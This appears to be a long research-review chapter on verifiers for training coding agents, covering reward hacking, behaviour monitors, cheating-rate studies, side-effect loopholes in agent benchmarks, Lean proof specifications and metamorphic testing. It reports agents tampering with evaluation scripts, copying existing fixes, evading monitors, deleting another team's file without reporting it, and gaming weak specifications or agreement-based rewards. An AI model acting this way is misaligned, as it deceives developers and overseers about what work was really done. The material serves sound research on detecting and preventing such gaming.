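GenProg can only rearrange code, but a coding agent can also read the tests, inspect the project's history and, in some environments, search the internet, which gives it ways to pass without fixing anything. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) treats reward hacking as a special kind of false accept, in which the agent actively exploits a weakness instead of benefiting from it by accident.

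One of its main examples fits that description badly. An agent that finds the original developers' fix and copies it submits correct code, so accepting it is correct if the oracle is only meant to judge the code. Accepting it is a mistake when the result is used as a reward, because the reward was supposed to teach the agent to repair programs and the agent has learned to look up repairs. A test suite that checks only the finished code can't detect how the agent got it.

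The Qwen Team first reviewed attempts by its own model Qwen-Turbo to see which suspicious behaviours correlated with passing. It had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it. Of all attempts, 60.0% passed. The agent tampered with the evaluation scripts in 8.3% of attempts, and only 41.5% of those passed. It retrieved an existing solution in 4.3%, and 72.3% of those passed. The team takes this to suggest that cleaning up the environment had removed much of the benefit of tampering, but not of retrieving solutions. That is plausible, but the correlations are tiny (0.054 between retrieving a solution and passing), and an agent may tamper mostly on tasks it would have failed anyway.

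The team then trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a behaviour monitor. The monitor records the agent's commands, internet access, opened and edited files, and final code, and compares them with a list of high-risk patterns. A match reduces the reward. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer inspected fresh attempts, concentrating on those that had passed or had triggered the monitor. New shortcuts that recurred were added to the list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, as percentages of all attempts. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

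| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged attempts | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passes that the monitor flags | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passes that it doesn't flag ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. During that model's training, the pass rate could stay high while clean passes fell sharply towards the end.

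The monitor used in training also defines "clean". If training penalises whatever the monitor flags, flags will become rarer whether the agent gives up shortcuts or switches to ones the monitor misses, which then count as clean passes. We should expect the fall from 28.57% to 0.56% in either case.

The rise in clean passes also has more than one possible explanation. The monitored model may have become better at fixing bugs, or both models may have been able to fix many of the same bugs honestly, but the unmonitored one took shortcuts instead. The total pass rate, which doesn't depend on the monitor's labels, fell by 7.7 points, and this suggests that some passes had depended on shortcuts. The drop doesn't show how many of the remaining passes are honest. Updating the list during training makes hidden shortcuts less likely, but only if the reviewer recognises new shortcuts.

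A better test would put both trained models in an environment with no route to existing solutions and judge their code with tests that neither model could read or alter. Alternatively, people could inspect a sample of the clean passes. Government evaluators have made similar checks on monitors that measure cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated how much its monitor missed by checking it against cheating that people had identified by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. At NIST, the US standards institute, people confirmed every case of successful cheating that the institute reported, but they would not have seen cases that its tool missed. If a monitor also shapes the reward, the sample would have to come from the end of training, because a policy that has learned to avoid the monitor will produce different shortcuts from the ones it started with.

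*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting shortcuts in its tasks. Because the designers know what they planted, a program can reliably detect whether an agent used it. The benchmark is a good independent check on a monitor, although it can count only the planted shortcuts, and an agent may find others.

Developers can also search for the gaps before the agent does. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked their own verifiers for *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long programming tasks, on the assumption that any code from the agent may be hostile. Several attacks earned full credit for a step without doing the work. In a task about making code faster, one attack reused stored results instead of computing them and reached a measured speedup of 194 times, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. Zeng and colleagues blocked it by changing the inputs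 at every timed call. They also grade each step in a separate environment, where the agent's code can neither change its own score nor read the expected answers. These defences avoid the monitor's problem because they don't rely on recognising bad behaviour, but they still require somebody to have thought of the attack.

### How often current models cheat

Rates of cheating now differ widely between models. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 16.6% and 44.1% for the four models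 with downloadable weights, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Small differences near the top of the list mean little, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than deceiving a test. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The agent met its stated goal, which didn't mention this kind of damage, and no verifier accepted wrong code.

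The rates also depend on what agents are told and what they see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before agents had any teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

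Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated. Rejecting an attempt during training makes similar attempts less likely, but a rejected attempt in a shared record remains available for others to copy. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents previously exposed to an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. None of these agents were being trained, so the selection pressure came from the search they carried out together.

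### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Qwen Team applies the law to training and calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective".

This is too strong as a claim about every imperfect reward. A verifier that rejects some correct work but never passes wrong work is imperfect, yet it still rewards only correct work. Purely random errors also don't give wrong work a higher expected reward than correct work, as long as J is positive. Even real gaps may do little harm for a while. In Zhang's experiment with weak tests, the share of false accepts stayed flat through training.

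*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022), which the Qwen Team cites, calls a reward hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. The paper proves that if the policy can be any mixture of behaviours, a reward that ranks policies differently from the true reward is always hackable, unless one of the two is constant. This covers nearly every imperfect reward, but it shows only that harmful changes exist, not that training will make them or end with them. With the verifier that never passes wrong work, for example, one policy might always write correct programs in a form that the verifier fails, and so earn nothing. Another might write accepted programs 10% of the time and wrong ones otherwise. Moving from the first to the second raises the reward and lowers correctness, so the reward is hackable. Yet a policy that maximises this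 reward will always write correct programs.

Whether training finds a shortcut depends partly on how often the policy tries it. If the policy would take a shortcut once in a million attempts, nine million attempts (roughly the number in one pass through the questions in *DeepSeekMath*) will almost certainly include it. If the policy would take it only once in a billion attempts, the chance of seeing it in those nine million is below 1%.

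How strongly training reinforces a shortcut depends on the other attempts at the same task. A shortcut that provides the only pass in a group of 64 gets the advantage of about 7.9 calculated earlier. If 48 honest attempts also pass, its advantage is only about 0.55. Shortcuts should therefore spread most easily on tasks that the policy can rarely solve honestly, which are also the tasks where sampling attempts until one passes returns mostly wrong work. Some of these tasks can't be solved honestly at all. The Qwen Team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely than others to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Removing such tasks from training would leave fewer cases where a shortcut passes and no honest attempt does.

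The claim of inevitability is therefore doubtful for a small model that rarely finds a gap by chance. It is much more convincing for capable agents trained for a long time against a verifier that nobody repairs, because they don't need millions of attempts to find a shortcut. Even at 0.8% per attempt, the lowest rate that Faisal reports from Gray Swan's tests, about 40% of groups of 64 attempts would contain at least one shortcut.

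## Specifications, and changes nobody asked for

A verifier misses both honest mistakes and deliberate shortcuts in anything it doesn't check. One remedy is a specified oracle, which checks the work against a specification written in advance.

### Preconditions, postconditions and contracts

A function's specification usually has a precondition, which must be true before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. For the invoice function, the precondition could be that every invoice has a due date. If somebody passes in an invoice without one, the specification allows any result.

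Call the original list *in* and the returned list *out*. The repaired invoice check then becomes the full postcondition:

- Order: due(*out*_i) ≤ due(*out*_{i+1}) for every pair of neighbours in *out*.
- Rearrangement: count(*x*, *out*) = count(*x*, *in*) for every invoice *x*, where count is the number of times *x* occurs in the list.

Each half excludes programs that the other would let through.

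| What the function does | Order | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| returns an empty list | holds | fails |
| returns the first invoice over and over | holds | fails |
| removes repeated entries, then sorts by date | holds | fails |
| returns the list unchanged | fails | holds |
| sorts by amount | fails | holds |
| sorts by date, with ties in any order | holds | holds |

These failures show up only on suitable inputs. A sorting function that returns its list unchanged passes whenever the list was already in order, so even a perfect postcondition needs well-chosen tests to catch the bug.

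The second half of the check must count how many times each invoice appears, because a check that only compared which invoices are in the two lists would pass the function that removes repeated entries. The check must also use the list as it was before the function ran. Otherwise a function could empty the client's list and return it, and the check would pass because an empty list counts as sorted and has the same contents as another empty list.

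Programmers can put such conditions into the code. The simplest form is an assertion, which tests a condition at one point while the program runs. A contract sets a precondition that a function's caller must meet and a postcondition that the function must meet. According to Barr and colleagues, the programming language Eiffel was the first to offer contracts, and the Java Modeling Language later brought them to Java. Contracts can also contain invariants, which are conditions that every operation must preserve. For example, an account's balance must always equal the sum of its entries. An invariant is a partial oracle because a violation reveals a fault, but a program can satisfy the invariant and still be wrong.

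Barr and colleagues name two obstacles to specified oracles besides the usual lack of a formal specification. A specification simplifies, so it may leave out behaviour that matters, and its terms can be hard to match with the program's output. For example, the invoice postcondition compares dates, but a program may print "01/03/2026", which means 1 March in London and 3 January in New York.

### Code that merely runs

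Implicit oracles such as "it must not crash" avoid these obstacles. They also apply to every input, whereas a stored answer applies to only one. Testers use this in fuzzing, feeding a program large numbers of random inputs and watching for failures.

The counterpart in training is a reward for code that compiles or runs without an error. Such a reward can be a poor measure of correctness. In Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues' *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for two sets of tasks in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. On VeriBench, the harder set, 121 of its 153 programs compiled, and 61 of those then failed the tests. On Verina, 152 of 189 compiled and only 10 of those failed. So compiling was decent evidence of correctness on the easier tasks, but about half the programs that compiled on the harder ones failed the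 tests.

A reward for running without errors is also easy to earn. A program that catches every error and carries on will never crash, and its user finds out later that it did nothing. If an invoice has no due date, a function that stops with an error is more useful than one that invents a date, but this reward would favour the invented date. Running without errors is a sensible condition to check before others, and easy to apply, but it is risky as the whole reward.

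### The frame problem

The invoice postcondition covers only the returned list. If the function also deleted the client's address book, it would still satisfy both halves. A complete specification therefore needs a frame condition, which states what must stay the same.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, traces this difficulty to the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. In 1969 they tried to prove in formal logic that one person can start a conversation with another by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. The proof failed until they added the obvious premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after consulting the book. With *n* actions and *m* facts that might change, a logician may need *m* × *n* premises of this kind. An office program with 20 actions and 50 kinds of record would need up to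 1,000. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem, and in 1995 Alex Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter examined it in specifications of software procedures.

McCarthy and Hayes suggested one solution, which is to list what each action changes and presume that everything else stays the same. That makes the specification much shorter, but the list is easy to get wrong. Saving a record in real software also updates a timestamp, assigns a number, adds a line to a log and perhaps notifies somebody. Someone has to decide which of these changes are part of the job. A verifier that checks only whether the requested change happened leaves that decision out.

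### Two verifiers under audit

Abrich tested whether two benchmarks for AI agents check the frame condition. In AppWorld, agents use code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as a payment app. In WorkArena, they use a browser to fill in forms and place orders on ServiceNow, a platform for office work. Researchers use both benchmarks to train agents and to measure them.

For each task, Abrich edited a correct solution by hand to introduce an error. Some edits left out requested work or changed a value. Others added something nobody had asked for, by repeating the last write in AppWorld or filling in an extra form field in WorkArena. A separate check read the saved data to establish what the edited run had done, and then the benchmark's own verifier graded the run. Abrich counted a pass as a confirmed false accept only if the separate check had found the wrong effect.

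| Planted error | Benchmark | Runs | Rejected | Confirmed false accepts | Other passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 0 | 9 |
| unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The nine other passes in WorkArena were harmless because the form's default value happened to be the requested one. In the 33 AppWorld passes, repeating the call added no write that the check could count. Both verifiers also told similar tasks apart, rejecting all 118 runs that correctly solved a task differing from the requested one in a single detail, such as the amount or the recipient.

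The six false accepts in AppWorld come from two templates that generate three tasks each. In one, the agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests, and the edited one sends the last one twice. AppWorld's tests check that no existing request was altered and match the new requests to the expected shares by recipient, so two requests to the same person become one entry. This is the same mistake as comparing invoice lists without counting. In the other template, the agent adds songs to a queue, and the tests accepted a solution that added the same song twice.

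Abrich fixed this by adding a count to each template's tests. The added assertion required exactly one new request per person who owed money, or a queue longer by exactly the number of songs requested. The new tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct solutions. They also passed all 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13, though, the agent had started playing music without being asked, which neither version of the tests detected. A count protects against one kind of extra record, while a frame condition covers everything that should not change.

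WorkArena does check for unrequested changes. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task, but submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag is usually lost with the old one. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs. Abrich also tried running it after every field entry. It then caught all 12 runs that filled in the extra field first and all four that changed an extra drop-down menu last, but it gave full reward to all eight that filled in an extra text or reference field last. This is probably because a browser registers a change to such a field only when the cursor leaves it, which here happened on the click that submitted the form. A version that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs it was given and accepted all 12 correct ones.

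At least three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner template. Their rewards depend only on test results, so a run with a duplicate request gets the same maximum reward as a correct run. This differs from shortcuts that spread because they earn more reward than honest work. As Abrich points out, a reward that ignores the duplicate neither encourages nor corrects it. The duplicate could still spread along with a habit that increases reward. If payment requests sometimes failed without notice, an agent that sent every request twice would pass more often than one that sent each request once, and training would reinforce the habit along with the duplicates it produces.

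Nobody has shown that this happens. Abrich trained no model, and the published runs of older agents contain no undeserved passes. On other AppWorld tasks, 249 runs created a payment request. In 29 of those runs, the agent made the same call twice, and all 29 failed the task.

The audit also doesn't show how common such gaps are. Abrich planted the errors after reading the verifiers' code, so the contrast between omissions and additions partly reflects where Abrich looked. The three tasks from each template almost always get the same verdict, so the six duplicates are closer to two findings than to six. In WorkArena, 48 of the 84 planned comparisons produced no usable result. Abrich also runs a company whose products include tools for checking the effects of automated actions. But a separate experiment by Sun, which Abrich describes, gives the audit some support. Sun altered the saved data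 at the end of correct runs in three benchmarks, and the official evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed all changed something outside the task, though all were in the same benchmark.

A more general repair would compare the whole final state of the data with the expected one, as the benchmark τ-bench does. Designers then have to list the fields that may differ, such as timestamps, and provide several expected states for a task with several good outcomes. This is still the frame problem, but forgetting a field now causes a good result to be rejected, which people are more likely to notice than an unwanted change that passes.

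### Proof checkers as verifiers

Comparing final states still covers only the runs that somebody tries, while a proof can cover every input. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, in practice by a computer. To use formal proofs for verification, a designer writes the specification as a formal statement, and the agent submits a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. Finding the proof may take great ingenuity, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

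Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks need such proofs, partly because random tests can easily miss rare bugs. If a bug affects a share ε of inputs and a suite contains *k* tests drawn at random, the program passes them all with probability (1 − ε)^*k*. A program with a bug that affects one input in 10,000 would pass a thousand tests 90% of the time, and getting that below 5% would take about 30,000 tests. Well-chosen tests do better than random ones, but when the range of inputs is unlimited, a program can always pass every test and still fail on other inputs.

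They also argue from computability that no test suite can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, because no algorithm can. A proof checker avoids this limit because it only checks a proof about one particular program. The agent submitting the program has to supply that proof, so the difficulty moves from the verifier to the agent.

Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs, then gave it up to 50 attempts to prove each test-passing program correct and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove it wrong. It proved 29 of 142 programs correct on Verina and one of 60 on VeriBench. It proved none wrong, so the rest stayed undecided. Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. Used as a reward, this verifier would therefore have had almost no false accepts relative to its specification, but a very high rate of false rejects.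 A policy would have learned almost nothing on VeriBench, because nearly every attempt would have failed.

These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since used AI to write 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and today's models would surely settle many more of the undecided programs. The false rejects are a problem of capability, which is improving fast, but better provers don't help when the specification describes the wrong behavior.

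### A proof is only as good as its statement

The best case for proof checking so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although no person could have read it in that time.

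They didn't need to, because the statement is short: every zero of the function, apart from the well-understood ones at the negative even numbers, has real part ½. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already contained a formal version. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, as part of a project that also proved known theorems about the same family of functions. Those proofs are a good check on the definitions, since a wrong definition would probably have made some of the theorems false. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They checked an exported copy that couldn't run any code, in case the original contained something malicious.

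Ordinary software requests have almost none of this. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone tried to prove it in Lean. But a client who wants invoices sorted hasn't decided how to handle ties or missing dates, or whether the function may alter the original list. If a client wants the invoice page to be "easier to use", nobody can formalise the request without first making a series of decisions on the client's behalf. A proof can show that the program follows those decisions, but not that the client would have made them.

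AI systems now write many formal statements themselves, with mixed results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, reports that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a conjecture open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, so this isn't deception. But a reward for Lean code that compiles would be the same for those cases as for the rest.

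*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) collects cases in which an AI mistranslated mathematical prose into Lean. Its main example is OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The paper shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so although the Lean proof establishes the statement it contains, it doesn't verify the written argument. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often a translation of a typical specification goes wrong.

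Long definitions make errors harder to spot. In another AI project, the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, nobody is known to claim to have checked all the important ones, and the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

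That reasoning works for a theorem that mathematicians already believe, because a slip in the definitions would probably make the formal statement false, and so unprovable. Xena gives the example of formalising Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* ≥ 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement compiles but can't be proved. An error that makes a specification too strong therefore causes false rejects, and somebody will eventually notice that nothing passes and ask why.

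An error that makes the specification too weak has the opposite effect, because the proof gets easier. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote Lean specifications for six real bugs from SWE-bench that the projects' own tests had missed. One concerns a function that should list the rearrangements of a sequence that leave no element in its original place. The specification requires every rearrangement that the function's filter accepts to have this property. It doesn't require the filter to accept any, so a filter that rejects everything satisfies it. Amrollahi and colleagues left that requirement out on purpose, since they only needed to separate the buggy code from its fix. If the specification were used as a reward, a function that never lists any rearrangements would get the full reward.

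They regard gaps of this kind as the main way to game a proof-based benchmark, because the alternative is to find a bug in the proof checker. Such bugs are rare, although Xena mentions that Lean has had one, which is a good reason to use several checkers. A specification is also easier to review than a test suite because it states the intended property outright, so people can argue about whether that property is the right one. But a wrong model of the program can mislead reviewers too. Java's standard binary search had a bug for nearly a decade because the sum of two large numbers could exceed what the machine could store. Amrollahi and colleagues give this as an example of a bug that a specification would catch, but it would do so only if it described the machine's numbers. The faulty code could have been proved correct for ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit.

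The danger is greatest if the agent writes the specification as well as the program and the proof. Training would then favour the specifications that are easiest to prove, and the easiest are those that any program satisfies. Amrollahi and colleagues want human experts to review each specification once, when they build the benchmark. Their six specifications had a median length of 28 lines, but they chose them from about twenty attempts, partly for clarity. Training needs far more tasks than a benchmark does. At ten minutes each, reviewing specifications for as many tasks as *DeepSeekMath* had questions would take 24,000 hours, or about 13 years of one person's work. A large AI developer could afford that, but specifications for anything much harder than sorting invoices would probably take longer than ten minutes to review.

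## Metamorphic testing: relations between outputs

For many programs, nobody can write a full specification and nobody knows the right outputs, but a tester may still know how the outputs for different inputs should relate. Suppose a program *p* should compute eˣ. Few people know e^0.3 to ten decimal places, but e^0.3 × e^−0.3 = 1, so *p*(0.3) × *p*(−0.3) must equal 1, apart from rounding. If *p* wrongly returns 1 + *x*, the product is 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, which exposes the bug. This kind of rule is called a metamorphic relation, and testing programs against such rules is called metamorphic testing. The method dates from 1998.

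### Source input, follow-up input, comparison

Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, define a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a function *f* over two or more inputs and their outputs. If *X* is the set of possible inputs and *Y* the set of possible outputs, a relation over *n* inputs is a set

R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2,

that contains (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ)) whenever the inputs fit the relation. For the exponential, *n* is 2, the second input is −*x*₁, and the product of the outputs is 1.

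The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a source input, for example at random, and run the program on it.
2. Transform the source input into a follow-up input and run the program again.
3. Check whether the two outputs satisfy the relation. If they don't, the program is wrong.

The tester doesn't need to know the correct output of either run. The follow-up input may depend on the first output. If a program's shortest route from *a* to *b* passes through *c*, the tester can ask for the routes from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *b*. The lengths of these two routes must add up to the length of the first. A relation can also be an inequality. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example that adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results.

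A metamorphic relation compares a program's outputs on different inputs. It differs from a postcondition, which checks one run at a time, and from a comparison of two programs on the same input. Nobody has to write a second program, but an error that affects both runs can cancel out. A program that computes 2ˣ or returns 1 for every input still satisfies the relation for eˣ.

### How many relations come close to a full oracle

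In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), Liu, Kuo and colleagues measured how much a tester loses by having relations instead of right answers. They gave computer science students three hours of training, then up to ninety minutes per program to write relations for five Java programs. The students found 99 valid relations and 11 invalid ones that a correct program could break. Liu and colleagues planted thousands of small faults, one per copy of a program, and ran about 1,000 inputs under each method.

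They compared the relations with two extremes. A tester without any oracle notices a fault only if the program crashes, while a tester with a full oracle notices every wrong output. The score for a set of relations is

(faults found with the relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found with the oracle − faults found by crashes),

so 0 means no better than waiting for crashes, and 1 means as good as a full oracle.

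| What the program does | Planted faults | Valid relations | Relations needed for a score of 0.9, on average | Score with all relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finds nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| simplifies a state machine | 1,660 | 16 | 4 | 1.03 |
| packs items into several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 4 | 1.02 |
| multiplies sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 3 | 1.18 |
| covers a set with few subsets | 258 | 18 | 6 | 1.00 |

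Three to six arbitrarily picked relations were enough to close 90% of the gap. Scores above 1 are possible because the follow-up inputs sometimes triggered faults that the oracle's random inputs missed. Single relations varied a lot, with 19 of the 99 reaching 0.9 and 14 scoring below 0.1. Four experienced testers then grouped similar relations. Sets drawn from different groups found more faults, and did so more reliably, in 14 of the 20 combinations of tester and program.

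The students' relations also exposed three faults that were already in two of the original programs. Other researchers have found many more in widely used software. Chen and colleagues describe a test of C compilers that deletes the statements a program doesn't execute on a given input, then checks that the compiled program still behaves the same on that input. The test found over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM. An earlier attempt with other relations had found only one in GCC and one in another compiler, so the choice of relation matters a great deal.

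Still, the 90% figure describes small accidental faults in programs of under 1,000 lines, whose specifications Liu and colleagues had carefully checked. It doesn't measure the share of a policy's wrong attempts that the relations would catch. None of the faults were planted to satisfy the relations, whereas a process that keeps whatever passes would select faults that do satisfy them.

### Where relations come from

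Most relations come from people who know what the program is for. Chen and colleagues show that the form of a specification can make relations easy or hard to find. The infinite series for the sine makes it easy to see that sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), but much harder to see that sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*). The second relation is easier to find from the definition by triangles.

Researchers have tried to automate the search for metamorphic relations. Segura and colleagues describe one tool that runs a program many times and looks for equations linking its inputs and outputs. Another, tested on two programs, proposed a larger number of likely relations than 23 trained students did. An expert still has to confirm the relations, because a tool may infer a false one from a faulty program. *GenMorph* (2023), which evolves candidate relations automatically, still describes finding them as largely manual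 and laborious.

Both limits matter for training. A verifier can't take its relations from the agent's own program, because that program would satisfy them by construction. Unlike a tester with one program to check, a developer also needs relations for every task. A language model could propose them, but some might be invalid, as a tenth of the students' proposals were. The students' trainers could usually spot an invalid relation in under a minute, but checking the relations for 100,000 tasks would still take a long time.

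### Relations for the invoice function

The table shows three relations for the function that sorts invoices by due date. The source list contains several unsorted invoices with different dates and amounts. The tester adds new invoices to the front of the list.

| What the function does | Shuffle the input: same sequence of dates | Add an invoice with the latest date: it comes last | Add a copy of one invoice: output is one longer |
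|---|---|---|---|
| sorts by date | holds | holds | holds |
| returns an empty list | holds | fails | fails |
| sorts with the latest date first | holds | fails | holds |
| returns the list unchanged | fails | fails | holds |
| returns only the invoice with the latest date | holds | holds | fails |
| puts the latest invoice last, sorts the rest by amount | holds | holds | holds |

Shuffling the input catches only one of the five wrong programs. The program that returns an empty list and the one that sorts in reverse both pass, because their output doesn't depend on the order of the input, but both fail the check that a newly added latest invoice comes last. If the tester added that invoice at the end of the input, though, the function that returns the list unchanged would pass this check.

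The last program satisfies all three relations and is still wrong. A stronger version of the second relation catches it: after adding an invoice dated no earlier than any other, the sequence of dates must be the old sequence followed by the new date. Together with the known result for an empty list, this relation determines the whole sequence of dates, because a tester can build any list by adding its invoices in date order. But the relation would have to hold for every list, and a tester can try only some. It also checks only dates, so a function that returned invented invoices with the right dates would pass.

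A small mistake in a relation can make it reject correct programs. Suppose the shuffling relation compared the whole output instead of only the dates. Shuffling two tied invoices changes the output of Python's built-in sort, so the most natural correct function would fail. The function that returns an empty list, the worst program in the table, would still pass and be rewarded.

### Full reward for a constant answer

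A valid relation is one of Howden's necessity oracles, so a program that satisfies it may still be wrong. A reward based only on relations is highest for any program that satisfies them all, even if the program is incorrect.

This is especially dangerous when the relations require only that outputs match. If the reward checks only whether *f*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*x*)) for some transformation *T*, a function that ignores its input earns full reward. Segura and colleagues call a relation "tight" if outputs are unlikely to satisfy it by chance. Tightness helps catch accidental bugs, but it gives little protection against a policy. A relation that requires the same output after the input is shuffled is tight because random outputs would almost never match, but a policy can always satisfy it by returning a constant.

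The problem is worse when the relation applies to the policy's own answers instead of to a program it writes. Suppose that a model answers each yes-or-no question in two wordings and earns reward when the answers agree. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If its errors on yes/no questions are independent, a model that is right 70% of the time agrees with itself 58% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time agrees with itself 82% of the time. A model that always says "yes" agrees with itself 100% of the time, so a reward for agreement gives it a higher score than a model that honestly attempts the questions.

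Relations that require the answer to change rule this out. For example, the answer must switch between "Is this number even?" and "Is this number odd?" But a model that gets every question wrong also passes, since its answers stay the same and switch exactly when the right ones do. (The function e⁻ˣ satisfies the relation for the exponential in the same way.) A few questions with known answers would distinguish this model from one that gets every question right, so relations work better alongside other checks than as the entire reward.

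Software engineers have also proposed using metamorphic relations to guide a search. *A metamorphic testing approach for supporting program repair* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the test oracle in automated repair with these relations. Earlier repair tools often passed their tests by deleting functionality, and a search guided only by relations that require outputs to stay the same would run the same risk.

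### Rewarding the right kind of change

Xinqi Zhang (2026; not the Zhang who studied weak test suites), in *NormWorlds-CF*, trained models with a reward for keeping their answer when a change to the task was irrelevant and revising it when the change mattered. The tasks are small systems of rules that a program can solve exactly. In one example, one rule forbids apprentices from entering an archive, another permits entry during an emergency rescue, and the second takes priority. Alice, an apprentice on an emergency rescue, may therefore enter. If the emergency is removed, she may not enter, and if the priority is removed instead, the rules conflict. Adding an irrelevant fact does not change the answer.

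The model receives an original system and an edited one. It must name the kind of edit and list any changes in the answer, in the rules and facts that support it, and in the status of the competing arguments. There are four kinds of edit: reordering the rules or adding irrelevant ones leaves the outcome unchanged, while altering a decisive fact or a priority changes it. The test set has equal numbers of each kind, so a model that always reported "no change" would be wrong on half of it.

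Xinqi Zhang compared three rewards. The answer-only reward mainly checks whether the model described the change in the answer correctly, and the exact-match reward mainly requires the whole report to be right. The metamorphic reward gives partial credit, including for recognising whether an edit should change anything. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 240 new pairs after 40 training steps, averaged over three runs.

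| What the model got right | Exact-match reward | Answer-only reward | Metamorphic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| the kind of edit | 60.8% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| whether that kind changes anything | 79.0% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| the change in the answer | 61.0% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| the change in supporting rules and facts | 56.2% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| all the listed changes | 43.1% | 43.5% | 44.3% |

With the answer-only reward, the model reported changes too readily, which helped on pairs where the answer did change and hurt on the others. The metamorphic reward improved answers by as much, while avoiding most of the loss on pairs where the answer stayed the same. The model trained with the exact-match reward was still slightly better at naming edits. But in 44% of groups, all attempts earned the same exact-match reward, which left the policy nothing to learn from. This happened in 32% of groups with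 the answer-only reward and 11% with the metamorphic one.

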